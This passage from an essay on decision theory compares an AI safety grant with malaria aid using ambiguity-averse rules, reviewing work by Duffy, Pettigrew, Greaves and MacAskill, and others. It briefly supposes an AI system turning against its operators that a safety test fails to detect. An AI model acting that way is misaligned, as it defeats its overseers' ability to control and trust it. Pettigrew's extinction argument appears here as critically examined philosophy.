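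RAND itself has published work in a similar spirit. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keeping its later options open. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks.) Rich Girven describes 52 two-hour exercises in which officials, researchers and company leaders played through one of nine AI crises. The exercises are meant to show which decisions and plans governments would need. Players can come up with moves that no modeller would have programmed, but nine scenarios are very few by RDM's standards.

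### Adaptive plans

Lempert and colleagues observe that robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning they change as new information arrives. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes 2005) gives the example of a climate safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost. A donor could similarly hold the million, make the AI grant if an agreed warning sign appears, and give the money to aid if none appears by a set date.

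Suppose the only two priors are those under which the AI grant saves 8 and 8,000 lives, the sign reliably shows which is right, and the delay halves what the AI grant can achieve. The plan then saves 200 lives under the pessimistic prior and 4,000 under the optimistic one. Under both priors, it does at least as well as giving to aid now and meets a threshold of 200 lives, whereas making the AI grant now misses that threshold under the pessimistic prior. A donor using minimax regret would still make the AI grant at once, because its largest regret is 192 lives, compared with 4,000 for waiting. Waiting would have the smaller largest regret only if the delay reduced the number of lives the grant could save by less than 2.4%.

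Real signs are less reliable. If the sign appears only 30% of the time when the optimistic prior is right, the plan's value under that prior falls to 1,340 lives. If it also appears 20% of the time when the pessimistic prior is right, the plan saves about 161 lives under that prior and no longer matches aid.

Staging the grant is another form of adaptation. The donor could give $200,000 to a research group now and the rest if the work goes well. Before giving the rest, the donor could learn about the parts of r that people can observe, such as whether the group develops a method that works on current systems and whether any AI company adopts it. The donor wouldn't learn whether the method would prevent a catastrophe, and would learn almost nothing about p. Some ambiguity-averse donors would refuse such information even if it were free, so staging is less attractive to them.

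Mengesha and colleagues list Dutch flood protection among the fields that already monitor and adapt. Dutch engineers can monitor the sea level over decades and raise the dikes as it rises, and a moderate flood shows them where the defences are weak. An AI catastrophe that kills everyone would leave nobody to revise the plan, so all the learning has to come from earlier signs that leave enough time to act. For example, a sign that comes two years before the catastrophe is too late to start research that takes ten years to mature.

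*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research, but warns that the uncertainty may not resolve before governments have to make consequential decisions. Agreeing on a trigger is also difficult. Mengesha and colleagues note that AI developers publish quite different thresholds for dangerous capabilities and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a system has crossed one. A single donor has an easier task because nobody else needs to agree that the trigger has been met. But by the time the evidence is clear enough to persuade a cautious donor, it will probably have persuaded governments and larger funders too, and another million dollars may then do much less good than it would have earlier.

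## When even the direction of an effect is in doubt

So far the example has kept the relative reduction r above zero, so the AI grant could be nearly useless but never harmful. But Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, so they would expect a grant that led to such restrictions to have a negative r.

### How money for AI safety could do harm

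Safety research can speed up AI development. A method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, and the revenue pays for stronger systems sooner. If the harder safety problems remain unsolved when those systems arrive, the grant that funded the research has raised the probability of catastrophe.

A grant can also create false confidence. Suppose it pays for a test of whether an AI system would turn against its operators. If the test misses the most dangerous systems, a company may release one that it would otherwise have held back.

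Campaigns and lobbying can also backfire. A badly designed rule could push AI development toward less careful companies or countries, and a clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue that the next government has a reason to oppose.

Similar worries come up in other work on catastrophic risk. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) takes several examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens, done to prevent pandemics, might help someone build a weapon. Publicity about catastrophic risks might give ideas to people who want to cause a catastrophe.

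Apparently nobody has estimated how often money for AI safety backfires or how badly, so a negative r is even more of a guess than a positive one. If, for illustration, r ranges from minus 1 in 100,000 to plus 1 in 100,000, the grant could raise the risk by as large a fraction as it could lower it. With the baseline p at 10%, the AI grant is then worth between −8,000 and 8,000 lives.

### The rules when the AI grant can backfire

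The table gives the figure each rule compares. Higher is better in the first three rows, and lower is better in the last two.

| Rule | Aid grant | AI grant | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, counting only the grant's effect | 200 | −8,000 | Aid |
| Maxmin, rating the whole world (change in survivors under the worst prior) | 200 | −8,000 | Aid |
| Alpha-maxmin, 75% on the lowest | 200 | −4,000 | Aid |
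| Largest expected regret | 7,800 | 8,200 | Aid |
| Largest state regret | 7,999,999,800 | 8,000,000,200 | Aid |

Maxmin chose the AI grant when the donor judged outcomes for the whole world, because the grant worked like insurance. It no longer works that way if the grant might increase the risk. The worst prior then combines a 10% baseline risk with a harmful grant, which raises expected deaths from 800 million to 800,008,000.

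The possibility of harm also lowers the threshold for choosing aid under alpha-maxmin. The AI grant is now worth 8,000 × (1 − 2α) lives, where α is the weight on the worst case, so it beats aid only if α is below 48.75%, compared with 97.6% when the grant could do no harm. A donor therefore no longer has to be extremely averse to ambiguity to choose aid, since giving the worst case half the weight is enough. A donor who applies alpha-maxmin to the whole world chooses aid whatever the weight, because the AI grant saves at most 80 lives under the prior where the world is safest.

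Calculating state regret requires including a world where the catastrophe happens only if the donor makes the AI grant. There, the AI grant does worse than aid by 8 billion lives plus the 200 that aid would have saved. Where only the AI grant can prevent the catastrophe, aid does worse by 8 billion minus 200. Aid's maximum regret is therefore lower by 400 lives out of 8 billion, which is a very weak basis for a decision.

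The margin under expected regret is also 400 lives, and it depends on the assumption that harm and benefit could be equally large. If the worst case for the AI grant were −7,500 lives, its largest regret would be 7,700, compared with 7,800 for aid, and the donor would choose the grant. If the worst case were half the size of the best, the grant's largest regret would be only 4,200. A donor who uses this rule has to judge how large a backfire could be compared with a success, and there is no evidence for that judgment.

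If the donor can divide the money, the two losses balance when 8,200s = 7,800(1 − s), so 48.75% goes to AI work. That limits the largest regret to about 4,000 lives. But it also puts almost half a million dollars into work that, under the worst prior, causes more deaths than the rest of the gift prevents. Under minimax regret, a death the donor causes counts the same as one the donor fails to prevent, so anyone who thinks causing harm is worse will not accept the advice.

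A donor who is neutral about ambiguity has less reason to worry. With only the two extreme priors, they choose the AI grant if the chance that it helps is above 51.25%. If p is known to be 1%, so that the grant is worth 800 lives or −800, the chance has to be above 62.5%. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. If they are right, a neutral donor who takes the higher baselines seriously can still choose the AI grant. A maxmin donor still chooses aid if even one prior in the set makes the grant harmful.

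### The long-run effects of aid

The comparison is still unfair to the AI grant because it counts everything that AI safety work might do but leaves out the effects of aid that no trial measures.

Some unforeseen effects are pure chance. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a priest who as a boy is said to have saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. Any rescue could have consequences like this, and so could a shopping trip that changes who meets whom. But beforehand, a donor has no more reason to expect a future dictator than a future benefactor, so the possibilities plausibly cancel out in their calculation. Greaves (2016) called this simple cluelessness.

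Greaves contrasted simple cluelessness with complex cluelessness, in which we have definite reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but these reasons do not cancel out and we have no clear way to weigh them. Her central example is the long-run effects of saving children from malaria, and Mogensen describes the difficulty in detail.

Population is one source of doubt. When more children survive, there are more people, but parents who expect their children to survive also tend to have fewer children. The Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now will make the population smaller. Many studies find that lower fertility offsets the deaths averted, while others find only a partial offset, and the studies are too different to settle the question. Even if they agreed, the donor would have to decide whether a larger population is good. It puts more strain on farmland and wildlife,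 but larger populations have historically produced more inventions, and some philosophers think additional happy lives are good in themselves.

Studies conflict on whether reducing malaria speeds up economic growth by improving children's development. Faster growth could fund better institutions, but it could also bring dangerous technologies sooner. When foreign donors supply bed nets, governments may face less pressure from citizens to run a good health service.

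We can see how this affects the choice by adding a long-run effect to the aid grant's 200 lives and assuming that this effect is unrelated to whether the AI grant helps or backfires. The AI grant's effect again ranges from −8,000 to 8,000 lives.

| Long-run effect of aid, in lives | Total value of aid | Largest expected regret of aid | Largest expected regret of AI grant | Maxmin choice | Minimax regret choice |
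|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 7,800 | 8,200 | Aid | Aid |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | −800 to 1,200 | 8,800 | 9,200 | Aid | Aid |
| −1,000 to 500 | −800 to 700 | 8,800 | 8,700 | Aid | AI |
| −10,000 to 10,000 | −9,800 to 10,200 | 17,800 | 18,200 | AI | Aid |

Under maxmin, aid's lead shrinks by one life for every life that might be lost in the long run because of it, and disappears at 8,200. In the original example, where the AI grant saves at least 8 lives, a possible long-run loss of more than 192 lives reverses the choice. Under minimax regret, aid keeps its margin of 400 lives if the possible long-run harm and benefit are equally large, though the margin matters less as the regrets grow. Aid loses if the possible harm exceeds the possible benefit by more than 400 lives.

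A loss of 1,000 lives from these effects would mean five deaths for every life aid saves, which is hard to believe if the donor counts only people now alive. It is easier to believe if the donor also counts future people. The lowest estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use for the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, so aid would cause an expected loss of 1,000 lives if it raised the probability of extinction by 1 in 100 billion. The AI grant's range would also grow, to 100 million lives in either direction, and the 200 lives that aid saves today would hardly matter to the comparison. The donor would mainly be comparing the grant's intended effect on the chance of extinction with aid's accidental one, and both are uncertain.

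Restricting the count to living people therefore simplifies the arithmetic and also removes most of the doubt about aid's long-run effects from the comparison. A donor who cares only about the present generation can make this restriction and rely on the measured results, but one who makes it only because the future is hard to think about still needs a reason to leave the future out.

### Rules that leave options unranked

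Every rule so far ranks one grant above the other, even when their regrets are enormous and differ by only a few hundred lives. Other rules allow the donor to conclude that neither grant is better.

The economist Truman Bewley developed the simplest of these, unanimity, in the 1980s. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. If the priors disagree, the options are unranked. This differs from a tie, where a slight improvement to one option makes it better. The AI grant in the original example, which ranges from 8 to 8,000 lives, would remain unranked against aid whether aid saved 201 lives or 300.

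Unanimity compares two options at a time, so the donor also needs a rule for choosing from a list. Two are common:

- Maximality permits any option that no single alternative beats under every prior.
- E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, permits only options that are best under at least one prior. Mogensen calls it the liberal rule.

Both permit either grant in the original example, and still do when the AI grant can backfire. But they rule out leaving the money in the bank, because the aid grant saves 200 lives under every prior and leaving it there saves none. That changes if aid's long-run effects could cause more than 200 deaths. Doing nothing is then better than aid under one prior and better than the AI grant under another.

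Bewley added the assumption of inertia, under which people keep doing what they are already doing unless an alternative is better under every prior. A donor who starts with the money in the bank would move it to aid but not to an AI grant that might backfire. A donor who already funds AI safety would continue. So two donors with the same beliefs could make different choices only because they started from different positions.

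E-admissibility and maximality can permit different options when there are more than two to choose from. The donor who does not know whether technical research or regulation matters more is again an example. Whichever one matters would save 600 lives, and the other 8. Aid would save 200 lives, which is not the best result under either prior, so E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits it, because neither research nor regulation beats it under both priors.

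Whether E-admissibility permits aid also depends on which other options are available. If the only options are research and aid, the rule permits aid, which is better than research under the prior that favours regulation. Adding regulation makes aid impermissible, although regulation is not better than aid under every prior. Mogensen counts this against the rule. He also objects that it rules out Ellsberg-type ambiguity aversion, because no single prior supports both of the bets that ambiguity-averse people prefer. Maximality allows such preferences.

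Maximality's verdicts can also depend on which options are available. If the donor can also split the money equally between research and regulation, which saves 304 lives under both priors, aid is no longer permissible because the split beats it under both. Research remains permissible. This dependence is easier to defend, because the new option is better than aid whichever prior is right.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a more serious problem, which arises when choices come one after another. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow could be anything from 10% to 80%. You can accept or refuse a bet that pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But each bet is worth taking at some of these probabilities and not at others, so maximality lets you refuse both. To call that irrational, you have to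 accept that a series of permissible choices can add up to an impermissible one. E-admissibility has the same problem.

Mogensen thinks maximality is plausible enough that nobody can rule it out, because every alternative he considers has comparable faults. He concludes that altruists should be wary of conclusions that conflict with it, though he does not claim it is correct. Its main attraction is that it does not require a preference where the evidence supports none.

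### Whether aid can be ranked above a lesser charity

The permissiveness of maximality is harder to accept if, as Mogensen argues, it extends beyond speculative projects to comparisons that look obvious. For example, the Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. A million dollars would pay for about 133 wishes, while the aid grant saves 200 lives.

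An impartial donor should prefer funding nets to granting wishes if everything else is equal, but Mogensen argues that it is not. Most of the difference in value between any two donations lies in their long-run effects, because the future could contain so many more people than the present. The evidence on those effects is so incomplete that a reasonable set of priors includes some under which granting wishes has the higher expected value. Under maximality, the donor is then not required to prefer nets.

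Kollin and colleagues put simplified numbers on the case. A child saved by nets gains 10, and a child whose wish is granted gains 1. Future generations lose 100 if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it does not. The chance of running out is 30% after a donation to Make-A-Wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% after a donation to nets, because of population growth. The expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for nets. Nets have the lower expected value if their chance of running out is above 36%. The immediate benefits have very little effect on the result, even though one is ten times the other.

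The argument depends most on the claim that the set of priors is wide enough, which Mogensen admits he cannot prove. There is no accepted theory of how wide a set the evidence requires. He relies on an intuition that he thinks most people share, and says that those who disagree should explain why. He is inclined to believe that funding bed nets is better than granting wishes, but he cannot find a decision theory that supports this belief, takes the long run seriously and does not understate our uncertainty.

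E-admissibility might do better. If a prior makes nets look bad because they increase the population, then paying for family planning should look better than granting wishes under the same prior. If, under every prior that makes nets look bad, some such alternative looks better than Make-A-Wish, then Make-A-Wish is never the best choice and E-admissibility forbids it. Mogensen is not sure that suitable alternatives exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or have made things worse.

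He expects projects aimed directly at the long-run future, including work on AI, to fare no better, because nobody can observe whether they achieve their ultimate aims. So under maximality, a donor may choose the AI grant, aid or Make-A-Wish.

### How low a reasonable estimate can go

Greaves and MacAskill reply that a reasonable set of priors is not that wide. They work out what someone would have to believe to think AI safety work less valuable than nets. Suppose there will be only 100 trillion future people, the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion of careful spending would remove 0.001% of that risk. The spending then saves

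100 trillion × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives,

or 0.001 lives for every $100. Nets, on their figures, save 0.025. They call this combination of beliefs unreasonable. They also doubt that any reasonable set of priors contains an estimate that low, though they are less confident of this.

If the money can only help, and future people count, their reply is strong. They estimate a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, of which $1 billion removes 1%. On those estimates, each $100 saves 100 lives even with the smallest future they consider, 4,000 times as many as the same money spent on nets. If the 0.1% is right, the comparison reverses only if $1 billion prevents fewer than 1 in 400,000 catastrophes.

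The reply does not help a donor who counts only people now alive, for whom the same estimates already favoured aid. The running example's lowest value for the AI grant is 8 lives per million dollars, or 0.0008 per $100, which is below the excluded figure. That value follows from a baseline of 0.1% and an r of one in a million, neither of which is an eccentric belief.

The reply also doesn't deal with backfire. Suppose the $1 billion either removes 1% of the risk or adds 1% to it. A larger future then means more lives lost if the money adds to the risk, so an enormous future no longer favours AI safety by itself. With 100 trillion future people, $100 is worth 100 × (2q − 1) lives, where q is the chance that the money helps. It beats nets if q is above about 50.01%. That standard is easy for a single best guess to meet, but unanimity requires every prior in the set to meet it, and a prior that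 puts q at 49.9% would make the AI work worse than nets. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone could reasonably hold that prior. Greaves and MacAskill say that success is more likely than harm, which is a reason to expect q to be above one half, but not a reason to exclude every estimate slightly below it.

Kollin and colleagues think that Greaves and MacAskill are more confident than the evidence allows. They argue that even if we can be sure of the value of events that fix the course of the future, such as extinction, a donor still has to know whether a particular grant makes such an event more or less likely. They think the causal routes are complicated enough that a well-meant grant could have the opposite effect.

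### Unawareness

They also point to possibilities that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. This person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would not have thought of helping the scientific revolution along. Greaves and MacAskill accept that we may be in a similar position, but they think the donor can still use expected value by adding a catch-all possibility, "everything I haven't thought of", and giving it a probability and a value like any other.

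Kollin and colleagues answer that there is no principled way to choose those numbers. If the catch-all could have almost any probability, then a donor who includes it should have a wider set of priors, because a narrow set would imply knowledge that the donor does not have.

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the co-authors, has developed this into a general argument that impartial altruists have no reason to prefer any action to any other. Tremlett and Aldred (2026) listed its premises in *Announcing*, which opened an essay competition for replies, with up to $50,000 for an exceptional one. Roughly, the premises are that (1) preferring an action is justified only if it has higher expected value, broadly understood, and a feeling that it is good is not enough; (2) we shouldn't force a precise number, or even a best guess, out of very coarse information; and (3) our information about actions' total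 consequences is too coarse to compare them, whether we build explicit models or reason informally.

A commenter called Arepo objected that precise probabilities work well in short-term decisions and that long-term decisions are no different in principle. On this view, a donor could assign unforeseeable effects an expected value of zero and carry on. DiGiovanni replied that picking one precise probability over many others for no reason is arbitrary, and that the lack of a better method doesn't justify it. He also denied that unforeseen effects balance exactly. If they did, discovering one new possible consequence would upset the balance, since it should also change what we expect of the ones still undiscovered.

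In the running example, Arepo's proposal would return the estimate for the aid grant to 200 lives. It would not settle the effect of the AI grant, because people have thought of ways safety work might backfire.

### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

Kollin and colleagues propose a rule, which they call bracketing, that lets a donor act despite this. The donor ignores the people for whom it is unclear which option is better and decides based on the others. In the case of nets and wishes, one child is clearly better off with nets and another with the wish, while the effect on future generations is unclear. The donor therefore leaves future generations out and chooses nets, by 10 to 1.

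This simple version, bottom-up bracketing, can go badly wrong. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and also gives 10 units to either Bob or Carol, but we don't know which. Option B gives 20 units to whichever of Bob and Carol would get nothing under A. Either way, B does 20 units of good in total and A does 11. But for Bob and Carol separately, it is unclear which option is better, so under this rule we ignore both of them and choose A because of Ann's 1 unit.

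Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, in which the donor looks for the largest groups of people for whom one option is better in total under every prior. If the same option is better for all these groups, the donor chooses it. Here the largest group is all three people, and the rule correctly selects B.

The result of bracketing depends on whether the AI grant can do harm. If it might backfire, it could raise or lower each person's chance of surviving by up to one in a million, so it is unclear which grant is better for people who receive no nets. Children who receive nets gain far more from aid, about a 0.4% better chance of survival if the money reaches 45,000 of them. Aid is better for every group where the comparison is clear, so the donor chooses aid.

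When the AI grant can only help, it is clearly better for everyone who gets no bednet, and aid is clearly better for the children who do, so bracketing sets no one aside. Each grant is better for some large groups, which leaves the donor in the same position as maximality did. Bracketing thus favours aid over AI safety only for donors who think that safety work might do harm. The authors' broader claim, that bracketing favours helping people in the near future over trying to shape the distant one, depends in the same way on being clueless about the distant effects.

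The rule has other problems. It can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which seems impossible if the rankings are about which outcome is better. Kollin and colleagues suggest reading them as advice about what to choose, and they adapt the rule so that a donor who follows it through a series of choices does not give up value for nothing. A donor who accepts this has to give up the idea that the right choice is always the one with the best expected consequences overall. According to *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous entry in the competition, DiGiovanni was sympathetic to this kind of response before the paper but had doubts about it.

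Some such rule may be hard to avoid. One of the competition's judges remarked that any plausible moral view has to say that, other things equal, saving two drowning children is better than saving one. The children will also have unknown descendants and effects on the climate and politics, so anyone who takes cluelessness seriously has to explain why saving the second child is better.

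## Published comparisons that depart from expected value

The running example uses round numbers for two imaginary grants, but a few researchers have estimated what particular projects achieve and applied rules like those above to the estimates. The fullest attempt is *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which Laura Duffy wrote in 2023 for Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares ways of doing good.

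### Duffy's comparison

Duffy estimated how much good $1,000 does in nine cases. Two are in global health: the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, and a group that campaigns for road safety laws in poor countries and has about a 24% chance of succeeding. Three would help farmed hens or shrimp. The other four are projects to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Duffy defined these by their odds rather than their cause, so none is specifically about AI. A "conservative" project probably has some effect and is unlikely to backfire. A "risky" one has a larger expected effect but is less likely to do anything and more likely to do harm. For each type, the benefit lasts either 100 to 1,000 years or 10,000 to 100,000 years before another event undoes it.

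She measures outcomes in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. To include animals, she had to guess how likely they are to be sentient (75% to 95% for hens, 20% to 70% for shrimp) and how much they can feel compared with a human.

She then applied four rules other than expected value:

- Risk-weighted expected utility, Buchak's rule, gives extra weight to the worst states of the world. Duffy used eight states, which combine three questions: whether hens are suffering greatly, whether shrimp are, and whether a catastrophe destroys the future.
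- Difference-making risk-weighted utility, which she devised with her colleague Hayley Clatterbuck, applies the same weighting to the change that the donation makes.
- Weighted linear utility also looks at the change, but gives a harmful result extra weight according to how large the harm is, not where it ranks.
- Expected difference made calculates the donation's expected effect under many possible sets of inputs, then averages the results with extra weight on the lowest.

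Only the last rule concerns ambiguity, since the other three treat the probabilities as known. Duffy also added ambiguity aversion to the first rule by putting extra weight on the inputs that gave the lowest scores.

The table converts her scores, which are powers of ten, into rough amounts of good per $1,000. The units differ between columns, so the figures are best compared within a column.

| Project | Expected value | Expected difference, lower ambiguity aversion | Expected difference, higher ambiguity aversion | Difference-making risk aversion | Aversion to the worst states | Aversion to the worst states and to ambiguity |
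|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Conservative, 100 to 1,000 years | 630 | 400 | 320 | −63 | 79 | 40 |
| Risky, 100 to 1,000 years | 1,600 | 50 | −1,300 | −2,000 | 200 | −160 |
| Conservative, 10,000 to 100,000 years | 40,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 | −6,300 | 7,900 | 4,000 |
| Risky, 10,000 to 100,000 years | 100,000 | 5,000 | −130,000 | −200,000 | 20,000 | −16,000 |

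Ambiguity aversion favours bednets over some projects to reduce existential risk but not others. At the higher setting, the risky projects become worse than doing nothing, because the rule puts so much weight on the cases where they backfire. The conservative projects still do at least 20 times as much good as nets. This fits the running example, where the possibility of harm pushed an ambiguity-averse donor towards aid more than the width of the range did.

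Difference-making risk aversion counts much more heavily against these projects. Suppose you must choose between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000. Someone who maximizes expected value takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. If you would want at least 3%, then under Duffy's difference-making rule you would not give to any of her four existential risk projects. The table uses a threshold of 5%. So someone who says they prefer nets because the odds are "uncertain" may be objecting to the odds being small.

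The aversion to bad states also narrows the lead of existential risk work. The long-lasting conservative project does 2,000 times as much good as nets in the first column and about 400 times as much in the column for the worst states. Risk avoidance favoured insurance in Buchak's stylised example, but the two results may not conflict, because Duffy's model of the world's states differs from her other models in more than the attitude to risk.

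Risk attitudes also change the ranking within a cause. The road safety campaign and nets have nearly the same expected value, but even fairly mild difference-making risk aversion at least halves the campaign's value relative to nets. Campaigns to free hens from cages did over ten times as much good as nets under almost every rule, though this result relies on Duffy's guesses about what hens feel.

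In November 2023 Duffy corrected the report. She had overstated how many shrimp die before slaughter, and the correction raised the value of stunning shrimp from about 30 to 38 DALYs per $1,000. She also replaced her figure for the worldwide burden of malaria, which had included other tropical diseases, but this made no visible difference. Neither change affects the comparison of nets with existential risk work. However, the corrected summary table gives worse scores for the conservative projects under weighted linear utility. The long-lasting project's score fell from between −100 and −1,000 to about −6,300, which the listed corrections don't explain.

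Duffy warned that many of the inputs are guesses and that the results depend on them. She also ignored diminishing returns and indirect effects, and considered only single donations to single causes. The restriction to single causes matters because, as Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, both risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion can be good reasons to divide money between charities.

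### Rethink Priorities' wider models

Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* introduces the series that includes Duffy's report. One report in the series compares existential risk work with global health, counting only the next few generations. The researchers found that, on plausible assumptions, existential risk work is probably no more than ten times as cost-effective, and that its riskier forms do badly under some forms of risk aversion. In the running example, ten times the value of aid would be 2,000 lives, a quarter of the AI grant's highest value.

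Another report finds that the value of reducing existential risk is astronomical only under a few assumptions. The best known is the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which the risk of extinction is high now but will later fall and stay low. A short calculation shows why so much depends on it. Suppose instead that the risk is ρ in every century, for ever, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v ÷ ρ. A grant that removes a fraction r of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ρ × r, so it is worth

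ρ × r × (v ÷ ρ) = r × v.

The baseline risk cancels out, because a higher risk gives the grant more to prevent but also shortens the future it protects. With r at one in a million, the grant is worth a millionth of a century of human life, or about 800,000 life-years for a population of 8 billion. Saving 200 children adds about 14,000 life-years if each lives another 70 years. The AI grant would still be worth nearly 60 times as much, provided it can't do harm, but that advantage is far from astronomical.

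The series also covers decision methods that do not add up benefits. Contractualism, the theory that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, favours the surest global health programmes over existential risk work, even if the risk work has higher expected value. Another report proposes giving less weight to estimates of effects further in the future, because they are more uncertain. Rethink Priorities also built a cross-cause model in which users enter their own ranges for the inputs and see the spread of results. Two donors who reach different answers can use it to find which inputs they disagree about.

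### Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, took a risk-averse rule much further in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022). He grants some longtermists' view that the value of a future is the total happiness of everyone in it, minus their suffering. He then imagines a donor choosing between the Happy Future Fund, which reduces the risk of extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity.

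He considers four ways the future could go. One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy life. The last column, calculated from his figures, gives each future's weight under Buchak's rule when the donor raises probabilities to the power 1.5.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight in the risk-averse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10 billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
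| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 100 billion | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10,000 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable: 10 billion people for a billion years | −10 billion billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

One charity lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other raises it by the same amount. (Pettigrew writes one in ten thousand at this point, but his formulas and results use the smaller figure.) The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. So money spent on preventing extinction makes both the long happy future and the long miserable one slightly more likely.

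A donor who maximizes expected utility accepts the risk of the miserable future because the happy one is a hundred times as likely. The gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion units, while saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add at most 7,000.

The risk-averse donor gives the happy future only about a fifth as much weight as the miserable one. With the table's weights, giving to the Happy Future Fund lowers the score by about 9 million units, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount. Saving the hundred children raises it by up to 7,000 units, so the donor prefers hastening extinction to saving the children, and saving the children to preventing extinction.

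This donor isn't extremely cautious. Pettigrew points out that someone with the same attitude would choose 35 certain sightings of new birds over a 50% chance of 100 and a 50% chance of none. In Duffy's test, they would need about a 4.6% chance of saving 1,000 people to prefer it to saving 10 for certain, close to her moderate setting of 5%. The result requires an exponent of only about 1.4.

Pettigrew tests how sensitive his ranking is to his numbers. It holds for any baseline probability of extinction, and for any effect of the gift between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100, because extinction has a value of almost zero on this scale. The ranking is much more sensitive to the two extreme futures. At an exponent of 1.5, it reverses if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumes, or if the probability of the miserable future falls from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 24 million.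 At an exponent of 2, that probability would have to fall to about 1 in 100 million, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish between such figures.

### Replies to Pettigrew

One reply is that the happy future contains great art, science and friendship, whose value goes beyond the pleasure they give, while the miserable future contains no corresponding evils beyond its suffering. Pettigrew accepts that this could help, but at an exponent of 1.6, even making the happy future eight times as good is not enough.

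If humanity's survival were valuable in itself, however people fare, both long futures would be better and the result could reverse. Pettigrew answers that we value people's existence because of what they might do, such as caring for one another, and in the miserable future they never do it. He also does not think that people want humanity to survive regardless of the conditions.

Suppose both charities also use part of the gift to improve whatever future there is, doubling the chance of the happy future and making the miserable one less likely. At an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund comes out ahead with only a slight drop in the chance of the miserable future. At 1.7, the miserable future would have to become about five times less likely for the fund to come out ahead, and at 2, more than nine times. So a moderately risk-averse longtermist has reason to work on preventing terrible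 futures as well as extinction.

Others will take the conclusion as evidence against the rule, since hardly anyone would accept human extinction to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of lasting misery when a wonderful future is far more likely. Pettigrew expects many readers to reject one of his assumptions, either the longtermist values or the view that only outcomes matter, and says he doesn't know which conclusion to draw. A defender of the rule can add that expected utility also gives unwelcome results when the stakes are this large.

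Pettigrew also considers the objection that his rule can override a unanimous preference. Suppose either Ann or Bob will face a coin toss that gives them 12 units on heads and takes away 8 on tails. If Ann faces the gamble, Bob gets nothing, and if Bob faces it, Ann gets 1 unit for certain. Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is a little averse to it, so both want Ann to take the gamble. But the total is one unit higher if Bob takes it, whichever way the coin lands, so a rule based on the total gives it to Bob against both their wishes. Pettigrew replies that expected utility makes the same choice when applied to the total, so the problem is not specific to his rule.

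Pettigrew's donor knows all the probabilities, so his argument concerns risk avoidance. His conclusion follows less easily from ambiguity aversion alone. A maxmin donor who shares Pettigrew's values and judges outcomes by the value of the whole world would favour extinction only if their set of priors included one on which the miserable future is more likely than the happy one. Some people would include such a prior. The question doesn't arise in the running example, which covers only people now alive.

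### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, leave out the distant future because they think a policy that gave it overwhelming weight would impose costs that voters would never accept. They ask whether the United States should spend more on preventing catastrophes under the cost-benefit analysis that its agencies already use. This analysis still uses expected value, but it measures benefits by what Americans would pay to reduce their own risk of dying.

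"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years, it uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The AI figure combines a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. The combined risk is about 17% for the century and 1.85% for a decade, which gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years.

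They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in a few steps:

- A 0.1-point reduction saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
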